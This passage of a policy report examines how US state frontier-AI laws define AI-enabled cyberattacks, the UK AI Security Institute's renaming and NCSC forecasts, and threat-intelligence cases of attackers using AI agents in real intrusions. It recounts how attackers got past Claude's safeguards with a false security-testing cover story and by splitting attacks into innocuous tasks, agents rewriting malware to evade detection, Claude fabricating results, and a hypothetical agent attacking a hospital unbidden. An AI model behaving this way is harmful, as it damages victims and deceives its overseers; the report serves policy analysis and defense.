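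An agent might also attack the hospital without anyone directing it to. In this case, a company gives the agent a routine task, and the agent breaks into the hospital network and disables it, with nobody noticing until the attack is over. SB 1047 would have covered this because the model conducted the attack. The RAISE Act as passed would also have covered it, because disabling a hospital's computers would be a crime if a person did it. The three enacted laws cover it if the losses count as property damage. The developer would have 15 days to report the incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

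Many real attacks could fall between these two. For example, a group might give an agent one instruction, leave it running unsupervised overnight and collect the ransom in the morning. None of the enacted laws defines "meaningful", but they probably cover this attack, because the condition describes how the model behaved during the attack rather than who initiated it. They might not cover it if the group had checked in every hour, even though the damage would be the same.

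This gap is smaller in practice than the example suggests, because the definition covers foreseeable risk as well as past events. A large developer has to explain how it tests for catastrophic risk before anything goes wrong. If its model can disable a hospital network by itself, the developer has to address that risk, and in doing so will also learn a lot about what the model could do for a criminal group supervising it. The gap matters most for a model that greatly helps a skilled intruder but cannot finish an attack alone.

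### Causation

An intrusion has many causes. Criminals choose to attack, the software has a flaw, and the victim, such as a hospital, may have left a fix uninstalled for more than a year. Legislators had to decide how much an AI model must contribute to an attack before its developer bears any responsibility.

An early version of SB 1047 in effect used an uplift test. It applied to harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analysis. That test is right in principle, but it requires measuring how much difference the model makes, which the biological studies of 2023 and 2024 had shown to be hard. The later version used "caused or materially enabled" instead, and SB 53 uses "materially contribute". Neither phrase comes with a numerical threshold or a method of measurement.

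The RAISE Act as passed counted harm inflicted by a person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm through reasonable design or security measures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this test as narrower than California's. The amended act dropped the test but kept a provision that lets developers argue that someone else was responsible.

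SB 53 also excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form. In biology, this exempts textbook knowledge. Its effect on hacking is less clear, since attackers often exploit flaws that are already public. The exclusion would probably apply if a model only explained such a flaw, but probably not if it used the flaw to break into a hospital, because the risk would then come from the model's actions rather than from the information.

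### Financial damage

Much of the damage from cyberattacks is not physical. The $1.2 billion in the hospital example might include ruined data, the cost of rebuilding systems, a ransom and lost income from cancelled operations. Whether all of these losses count under a state law depends on a few words in its definition.

SB 1047 referred only to "damage". The RAISE Act as passed and the July draft of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which would cover many purely financial losses. The enacted SB 53 requires "damage to, or loss of, property", whether tangible or intangible, so ruined data probably qualifies, but it is doubtful that lost income does. If $300 million of the hospitals' losses were income from cancelled operations and a court excluded it, the total would fall to $900 million, below the threshold, even if the model had acted alone.

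California and New York also exclude any fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, from the damage they count. Without that exclusion, a modest intrusion could count as a billion-dollar catastrophe if the victim's share price fell sharply.

The enacted laws require the loss to arise from "a single incident", but ransomware groups tend to attack many victims one after another. Forty attacks costing $30 million each would add up to $1.2 billion. SB 1047 would have counted them together if they were a series of attacks on critical infrastructure, and the July draft of SB 53 would have done so if they formed one "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the enacted wording, a developer could argue that these were 40 separate incidents, each far below the threshold. That argument would be weaker if a single piece of malware spread to all 40 victims at once.

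### Security research

Security firms test computer systems by breaking into them with the owners' permission. They use many of the same methods as criminals, so a model that helps one group can help the other. None of the five bills and laws defines "cyberattack", so none explicitly excludes authorized tests.

The damage threshold excludes most authorized security tests, since a test is very unlikely to cost the client a billion dollars. The requirement that the model act unsupervised also protects researchers, who usually supervise their models. The RAISE Act as passed had another safeguard. It covered only conduct that would be a crime, and permission often makes a break-in lawful.

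In California and New York, a developer does not "deploy" a model when it shares the model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it, so this sharing does not trigger the public report that a release requires. Illinois has the same exception but also includes "researching" the model. Because the exception is for work on the model itself, a developer that gives a hospital early access so that the hospital can search its own software for flaws is probably still deploying the model, even if nobody else can use it.

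### Objections and replies

Industry's broadest objection was that legislators were acting before they had enough evidence. In its July analysis, the committee summarized critics' worry that early safeguards could stifle innovation. It responded with a passage from the International AI Safety Report, which warns that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities jump suddenly. Newsom had raised a related complaint when he vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he would not accept rules without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. After the veto, he convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows the group's recommendation to start with transparency.

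Critics also complained that the RAISE Act was too broad. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought it could be a risk to smaller companies. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, replied that it would not limit innovation. The act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, which supports Bores on who was covered. His reply does not address the vagueness of "critical harm", which would trouble large companies as much as small ones.

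Hochul shared some of industry's concerns. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced it with California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Her opening proposal was almost a copy of that law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in. Matching definitions spare developers from assessing the same model against several standards, but they also meant that New York adopted California's cyber clause, including its gap.

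Safety advocates thought the enacted laws were too weak. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #63* newsletter called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quoted the governor's own experts, who wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient". SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as originally passed would have barred the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, but the laws now in place do not. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. New York's maximum for a first violation fell by the same amount when legislators amended the RAISE Act.

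SB 1047 never became law, so it protected nobody. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state can penalize it if it does not. But the law defines a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so it is unclear whether the state can enforce promises about assisted hacking. A company might promise to stop criminals from using its model in attacks they supervise, and later argue that the promise was voluntary because it did not concern a catastrophic risk.

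The gap also seems inconsistent with how sponsors described their bills. In a New York State Senate press release, Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote that the RAISE Act would require companies to have a safety plan "so their products aren't used to hurt people", and the release included a warning about AI "in the wrong hands". The amended act fits that description for biological weapons, but for hacking it mostly covers attacks that a model carries out on its own.

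When Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the latest of these state laws, they strengthened the checks on developers but left the definition of a catastrophic cyberattack unchanged. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that SB 315 was the first state law to require independent safety audits, which begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) paraphrases the definition as "an unsupervised cyberattack".

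The states can still revise the definition unless Congress overrides their laws first. A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act has raised that possibility. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers, not the definition of "catastrophic risk". Officials in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their laws in annual reports, due from January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

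## The United Kingdom's move from AI safety to AI security, 2025 to 2026

While American states wrote laws for the developers of frontier models, the United Kingdom relied on the AI Safety Institute, a team of government scientists with no legal powers. The institute tested advanced models that developers voluntarily gave it access to. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. British officials then grew much more worried about AI-enabled hacking and responded mostly with testing, advice to businesses and a bill on the security of essential services. By November 2026, they had still not introduced the law on frontier AI that the governing Labour Party had promised.

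### What Kyle announced

Kyle made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's staff were scientists, "not politicians – nor should they be". He said they were studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it might undermine human control. They were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias, he said.

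The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also promised closer work with the defense ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps defend British networks.

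Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, including open ones that anyone can download. But he stressed that testing was "not a barrier to market access", so a bad result would not stop a company from selling its model in Britain.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would handle bias, one of the excluded subjects. It would do so through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a program that supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through its work helping organizations adopt AI responsibly.

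### Whether the institute changed or only its name

In one sentence of the February announcement, Kyle said both that the institute's work "won't change" and that it would have a "renewed focus". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Kyle said in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

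Most of the evidence supports Hogarth. The speech, the press release, the statement and the letter all list chemical and biological weapons first among the subjects for research and cyberattacks second. Kyle announced no new budget, staffing target or legal power in these documents, and he described the team as already the largest of its kind in any government. The press release left out the risk of losing control of AI systems, but Kyle called that outcome "catastrophic" in Munich and raised it again in the statement and the letter. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which would also have suited its old name.

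Critics thought the change narrowed the institute's work, and TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described "safety" as the wider term, covering chatbot misinformation and AI's effects on society as well as attacks. The headline's "pivot to cybersecurity" overstates the change, because biological and chemical weapons remained prominent. The article's point about society is stronger. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights later found that British regulators had no power to test AI systems before release. The institute did have developers' cooperation, but ministers had told it not to focus on bias, so a model that treated people unfairly could more easily reach the public before any British official had checked it for bias.

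Defenders of the change could reply that scientists can test whether a model can write a working exploit, but that deciding which opinions a chatbot may express involves political choices that belong to ministers and Parliament. An institute that depends on foreign companies for access also has good reason to avoid subjects on which governments disagree. The US government dropped "safety" from its own institute's name a few months later.

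The institute did exclude bias and free speech from its work and take on new work on crime, but its core work on weapons, hacking and loss of control continued under a new name. Some later changes went further. The institute moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government. Kyle had said in Munich that the results of tests on models from around the world could not be discussed publicly but would be shared with allies. But in July 2026 the institute and its US counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026).

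### How the NCSC's judgement hardened

The NCSC's analysts combine secret intelligence with public information to judge what attackers will do. Testing models is not their main job. They express probability in fixed phrases from a scale that British intelligence analysts share, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%, a "realistic possibility" is about 40 to 50%, and "almost certain" is 95% or more.

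In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving familiar methods. It rated how much AI would probably help three groups, from advanced states to amateurs, at each stage of an attack. Amateurs would gain most in phishing, where they started from a low base. Organized criminals would gain very little in writing malicious software and exploits, and even the most capable states had only a realistic possibility of gaining. AI would give almost no help with moving through a network after a break-in. Microsoft and OpenAI reported much the same three weeks later about the five state-linked groups using chatbots. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and the NCSC warned that one could change the outlook, particularly for zero-day exploits.

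By May 2025, the order of concerns had changed. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Attackers would almost certainly get better at exploiting known flaws in unpatched systems. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and AI would shorten it further. The report also identified a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defenses did not improve quickly enough.

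They still considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved, though on their own scale this left about a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Six months later, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which its model had done an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The forecast narrowly held, because people still made a few key decisions and had to check the model's results, some of which were fabricated.

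The NCSC's blog post of March 30, 2026 reported test results. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the tests used a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which attacks can be tried safely. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a realistic corporate network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the attack, and the models did badly at tasks such as working out how a program functions without its source code. Their activity was also fairly easy to detect.

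| | January 2024 | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of publication | Formal assessment | Formal assessment | Blog post on test results |
| Main concern | Phishing and research on targets | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Models completing many steps of an attack |
| Automation | Advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | More than half of a simulated attack completed |
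| Defense | AI will offset some of the threat | A divide between systems that keep up and those that do not | Attacks by current models are fairly easy to detect |

The progression is clear, but the last column measures something different from the first two. The formal assessments were forecasts about real attackers, who face alert defenders and may lack access to the best models. The blog post reported what models could do in a test, so it is firmer evidence of capability but weaker evidence of actual danger.

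The NCSC also changed its view of the balance between attack and defense. In 2024, it expected defensive AI to offset the threat, but could not say by how much. In 2025, it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defense by 2027. In 2026, Futurescot reported the agency's warning that frontier AI could shift the balance in favor of attackers.

### Advice to businesses

On April 15, 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Security Minister Dan Jarvis published *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to British business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They explained that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but new models were becoming able to do that work. The AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model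 it had assessed before. The ministers added that frontier capabilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. They did not say how the institute measured this, which made the alarming figure hard for companies to use.

They asked every business to do three things:

- discuss cyber risk regularly at board level and rehearse the response to a serious incident;
- obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and ask suppliers to meet its requirements;
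- follow NCSC advice and join its free Early Warning service, which alerts organizations to possible attacks.

The ministers acknowledged that they would recommend the same measures against ordinary attacks. The advice is reasonable because attackers usually exploit old software, weak passwords and missing backups, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns observed so far relied on the same kinds of weaknesses. Basic precautions would do less against a model that found zero-days in large numbers, although backups and a rehearsed plan would still limit the damage.

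The following week, the communications regulator, Ofcom, passed the warning on to operators of essential services in more measured language. It described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities, though it too saw "a clear escalation". The technology industry's trade body, techUK, largely agreed with the ministers. In a reaction printed in WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), it said that people had anticipated AI's effect on security for years, but that the speed and scale at which AI could find flaws had changed.

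### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Kendall and Jarvis also pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, which would strengthen protections for critical services such as hospitals and energy. The bill could reduce the harm from an AI-enabled attack by making these services harder to break into, but it was not about AI models.

Ministers considered widening the bill after AI agents under test broke into outside organizations in the summer of 2026. On October 12, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a major cyberattack on the UK was "likely, if not inevitable" and set out plans, which the Cabinet Office published in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). One idea was to use the bill to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

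Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the government would amend the bill, but ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that ministers were only looking at stronger protections. ITPro quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. She saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the plans. She said even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services. If so, a hospital attacked by an AI agent would have to report the attack, but the company that built the agent would not.

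The National Cyber Action Plan was also delayed. Kendall and Jarvis had written in April that the government would publish it "shortly", but in October Narayan was still saying it would appear "soon".

### The frontier AI bill that did not appear

Labour had promised a law that went further than this. Before the renaming, a minister told Parliament that the government would place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", as the King's Speech of 2024 had announced. The law would also strengthen the institute.

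The promise faded gradually. Evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published by UK Parliament, described rumors of another delay to the consultation and included a complaint that the government meant the bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". When a member of Parliament asked about progress in January 2026, Narayan replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When the subject came up in the House of Lords in July, the minister's opening answer, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentioned a "regulation for growth Bill" intended to help the economy benefit from AI.

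The government's AI update of September 7, 2026, listed no frontier AI bill. The next day, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support a proposed ban on developing AI far more capable than people, but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who wrote that proposal, also chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published its own recommendations on September 14. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a comprehensive AI bill, a single regulator with power to punish wrongdoing, and mandatory approval of high-risk systems before use. It noted that developers dealt with the AI Security Institute voluntarily and that the institute had "no statutory power". According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline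 to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026), the government had two months to respond to the committee's 20 recommendations.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. It credits the government with "important steps" on some risks, "especially around national security". The committee therefore wanted a law mainly because of concerns close to the subjects that Kyle had placed outside the institute's remit, rather than because of hacking.

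Such a broad law faced serious objections. Lord Harper, a Conservative who had served in the previous government, opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and balance them against their duties to support growth and innovation. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the data protection regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". These arguments are strongest for ordinary uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, where a regulator already exists. They are weaker for frontier models, because a bank or hospital regulator cannot examine a model before its developer releases it.

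Events in 2026 also showed the limits of voluntary testing. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new American models. The institute could not compel access, though it had regained it by October and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan's message to developers who could not control a model's risks, "do not release the system", was only a request.

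In November, a second parliamentary committee, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took up these weaknesses. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps, including no legal right to examine models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous development. The committee wanted legislation in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

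Separating the institute from the regulator has a practical advantage, since developers might share less with scientists who could also punish them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) had described the institute in October as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew. Under the committee's plan, the institute would keep supplying technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and the regulator could pause high-risk training or block a release.

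## Reports of AI in real intrusions, August 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, three months after the NCSC's forecast on automated attacks, Anthropic described an extortion campaign in which its model Claude had done much of the hands-on work. In November it reported a larger espionage campaign. Google and OpenAI published cases too. These threat-intelligence reports are published accounts of malicious activity that a company or agency has observed. They are the best public evidence that attackers were using AI agents against real victims, but most of that evidence comes from companies that sell the models.

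### How an AI company detects misuse

A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what customers ask for and what the model does. It screens this activity with classifiers that automatically flag suspicious requests. A single request seldom shows whether a user is malicious, because a thief and a hired security tester may both ask a model to check a server for known flaws. Investigators therefore look at the whole account, including how fast its requests arrive, how long the activity lasts and what else is connected to it. OpenAI (2025) linked one cluster of ChatGPT accounts to known hacking groups partly because an email address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

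According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), an Iranian state-backed group revealed the address of its control server and its encryption key to Google when it asked Gemini for help with a script that contained them.

When the model runs the commands itself, the company that provides it may have a nearly step-by-step record of the attack, which the victim may lack. The company usually knows less about who was responsible, because investigators have to infer that from language, working habits and choice of targets. It also sees only activity on its own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of groups that appeared to use several companies' models. The records give only indirect evidence of uplift, because they cannot show what the attackers would have managed without AI.

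### An extortion campaign against 17 organizations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal the company calls GTG-2002. The criminal used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software from the command line, in a campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including health-care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

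The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that included a cover story about contracted security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks, and then sorted the stolen files. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' data rather than encrypting it. Claude studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

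In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions" in this campaign. By November, it was saying that humans were still "very much in the loop" in the same campaign. Both descriptions could be true, but a reader who saw only the first would probably have thought Claude acted more independently.

Another case bears more directly on uplift for novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a shorter account of the same investigations, describes a criminal with basic coding skills who used Claude to build ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have made the essential parts work without the model.

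OpenAI reported less change in October 2025, writing that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models (OpenAI, 2025). It described accounts that fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence and used ChatGPT for phishing and scripts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes probable members of Russian-speaking criminal groups who used ChatGPT to develop malware.

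### GTG-1002 and the 80 to 90% figure

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage operation that drew wide attention to AI-enabled cyber offense, and spent the next ten days tracing it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

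The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
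|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and looked for weaknesses, on several targets at once | Almost nothing |
| Break-in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Approved access to sensitive systems |
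| Theft | Searched databases and sorted data by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Record-keeping | Wrote notes that let other operators continue | Nothing |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning, writing code and sorting files. The estimate does not measure how many attacks succeeded or what share of the important decisions Claude made. Anthropic inferred the figure from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but it did not publish a formula or explain whether the work of building the framework counted.

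Anthropic estimated that people did 10 to 20% of the "total effort" in the whole campaign. In one example from the report, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours on a break-in and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the time in these examples. Anthropic's estimate presumably included other human work, such as setting up the attacks.

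In those few minutes, people decided to break in and to steal, which would probably count as meaningful human oversight under the state laws on frontier models.

Claude also fabricated results, including passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check all of its output. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but did not estimate how much time the attackers lost. Bad passwords are easy to catch because software can test them quickly, but judging whether a stolen document is valuable may take someone who knows the subject.

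### Other state-linked cases

That same November, Google reported that APT28, the Russian group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, had attacked Ukraine with malware that queried a language model while it ran. The malware prompted Qwen, an open Chinese model, to generate commands for collecting information about the computer and copying its documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group had never before seen malware do this in a live operation. A programmer could easily have written such commands in advance, so the new method gave the attackers little new ability. Google listed five malicious programs with novel AI features and considered two of them experimental.

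In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* also described a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google did not report a successful break-in at either. Meanwhile, a North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits for them.

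The most detailed case involving a state is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic linked one operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them connected with Ukraine, diplomacy or military drones. The attackers stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

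Their AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, and rewrote it until they no longer did. Normally, when defenders learn to detect a tool, the attacker has to build another. Automatic rewriting could remove much of that work. Anthropic said attackers could now rewrite malware faster than defenders could respond, "at least in theory".

A second espionage case is harder to classify. Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organizations and used AI agents to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic identified only two of the operators as undergraduates, although CyberScoop described the operation as an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates. The operators collected foreign military documents of the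 kind a state intelligence service would prioritize, but Anthropic did not say that the Chinese government directed them. It also found that they concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which is odd for a state espionage program.

### Criminals and a lone activist

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, though an attacker still needed a valid password. Google told the vendor and thought this might have prevented the attack. The criminals' own mistakes probably also interfered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

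Google inferred the use of AI from the script's textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and invented severity score. It did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so it presumably had no record of their prompts. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model also found the flaw, although Google had high confidence that AI had supported both steps.

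The criminal cases Anthropic reported involved many more victims. Anthropic traced several of these cases to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and reached the data of about 200 of its customers. The attackers then collected login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the attackers used one stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

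A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and then built a searchable dark-web service that exposed the names of people linked to a political movement.

All of the AI in the activist's campaign ran on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Some ShinyHunters affiliates also took victims' AI keys and used them for further attacks. Stolen keys make detection harder because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days while trying to access an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it.

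### How typical these cases were

Anthropic described its 2026 cases as "the most notable and novel" it had found, so they are not typical of misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the account holders had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 account holders (6.5%) had used it to move through a network after a break-in.

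In the second half of the year, however, attackers used Claude less for phishing and building tools, and more for finding accounts and extracting data inside a victim's network. Using their own scoring system, the researchers rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half and 56% in the second. They acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the increase. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for every account Anthropic banned.

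Agents acted more autonomously in the September 2026 cases than in those of 2025, and more kinds of attacker used them. In most cases, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit. Anthropic noted that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy did not always mean more damage. Its hacking cases all involved theft, extortion, exposure of private data or espionage, and it described no attackers cutting off power or shutting down a hospital.

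### The dispute over GTG-1002

Skeptics had good reasons to question the GTG-1002 report, because readers outside the investigation could not check its account. The report contains no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could use to search their own systems for the same intruder. It also names no victims and does not give the evidence for blaming China.

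The campaign was also open to a less dramatic reading. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on free tools that security testers already use, and testers had automated parts of their work long before language models. Getting into a handful of about 30 targets is a modest result for a well-resourced state group. Anthropic also stood to gain from the story, because a campaign "largely executed without human intervention", as it put it, makes Claude look powerful, and the report urged security teams to adopt AI for defense, which Anthropic sells. The suspicion persisted. After the September 2026 report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

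Anthropic had notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organizations, so some people outside the company did receive evidence. That may have been enough to protect the known victims, but it did not help organizations that Anthropic had not identified. The charge of self-promotion is only partly convincing, because the report also included facts that reflect poorly on Claude. Attackers had fooled it with a cover story, and it had then given them false results.

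Anthropic replied that the advance lay in coordinating the ordinary tools. Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 had used 30 known techniques, a number similar to those for dozens of medium-risk accounts, but gave it the maximum risk score of 100 because its agent had linked them into a whole operation. The score explains Anthropic's reasoning but cannot independently confirm its account of the operation, since Anthropic's researchers designed the scale and supplied the data.

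Later evidence made it hard to maintain that agent-run intrusions were a marketing invention. Google, using its own sources, found a suspected Chinese group deploying agents against real companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published indicators for most of its hacking cases, and WDBO reported that the company had also included snippets of malicious code and prompts. For the Russian operation, Anthropic could point to a July report from Microsoft that described the same method of attacking hotel guests through Wi-Fi.

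The skeptics were right that the methods were familiar, and Anthropic itself wrote that none of the 2026 operations depended on an entirely novel technique. Familiar methods were still a concern because a single operator could use them against dozens of victims at once.

Anthropic is still the only source for the 80 to 90% estimate and the attribution to China. Guru and colleagues later wrote that GTG-1002 had compromised critical infrastructure as well as government targets, a claim that was not in the November report and that also relies on Anthropic alone.

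### The response that winter

After the GTG-1002 investigation, Anthropic expanded its cyber classifiers and began testing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It told security teams to "assume a fundamental change has occurred" and to try AI in their own work. House members held a hearing on AI-enabled hacking in December 2025.

The next reports from Google and OpenAI were less alarming. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reviewed the last quarter of 2025 and found that no state-backed group had yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities". Its analysts saw growing interest in AI agents among criminals and state groups, but no evidence yet that attackers were using them in the wild. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published the same month, included case studies on scams and influence operations but none on network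 intrusions.

These reports are compatible with Anthropic's, because each company sees its own service far better than anyone else's. They suggest that GTG-1002 was unusual for its time. Google's assessment changed quickly, and by May the same team described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale".

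## Why cyber misuse left more evidence than biological misuse

By early 2026, published reports described particular hacking campaigns in which attackers had used AI, including their methods and the number of victims. Nobody had published a comparable series of cases on biological weapons, where the evidence was mostly test scores, exercises on paper and one large laboratory trial.

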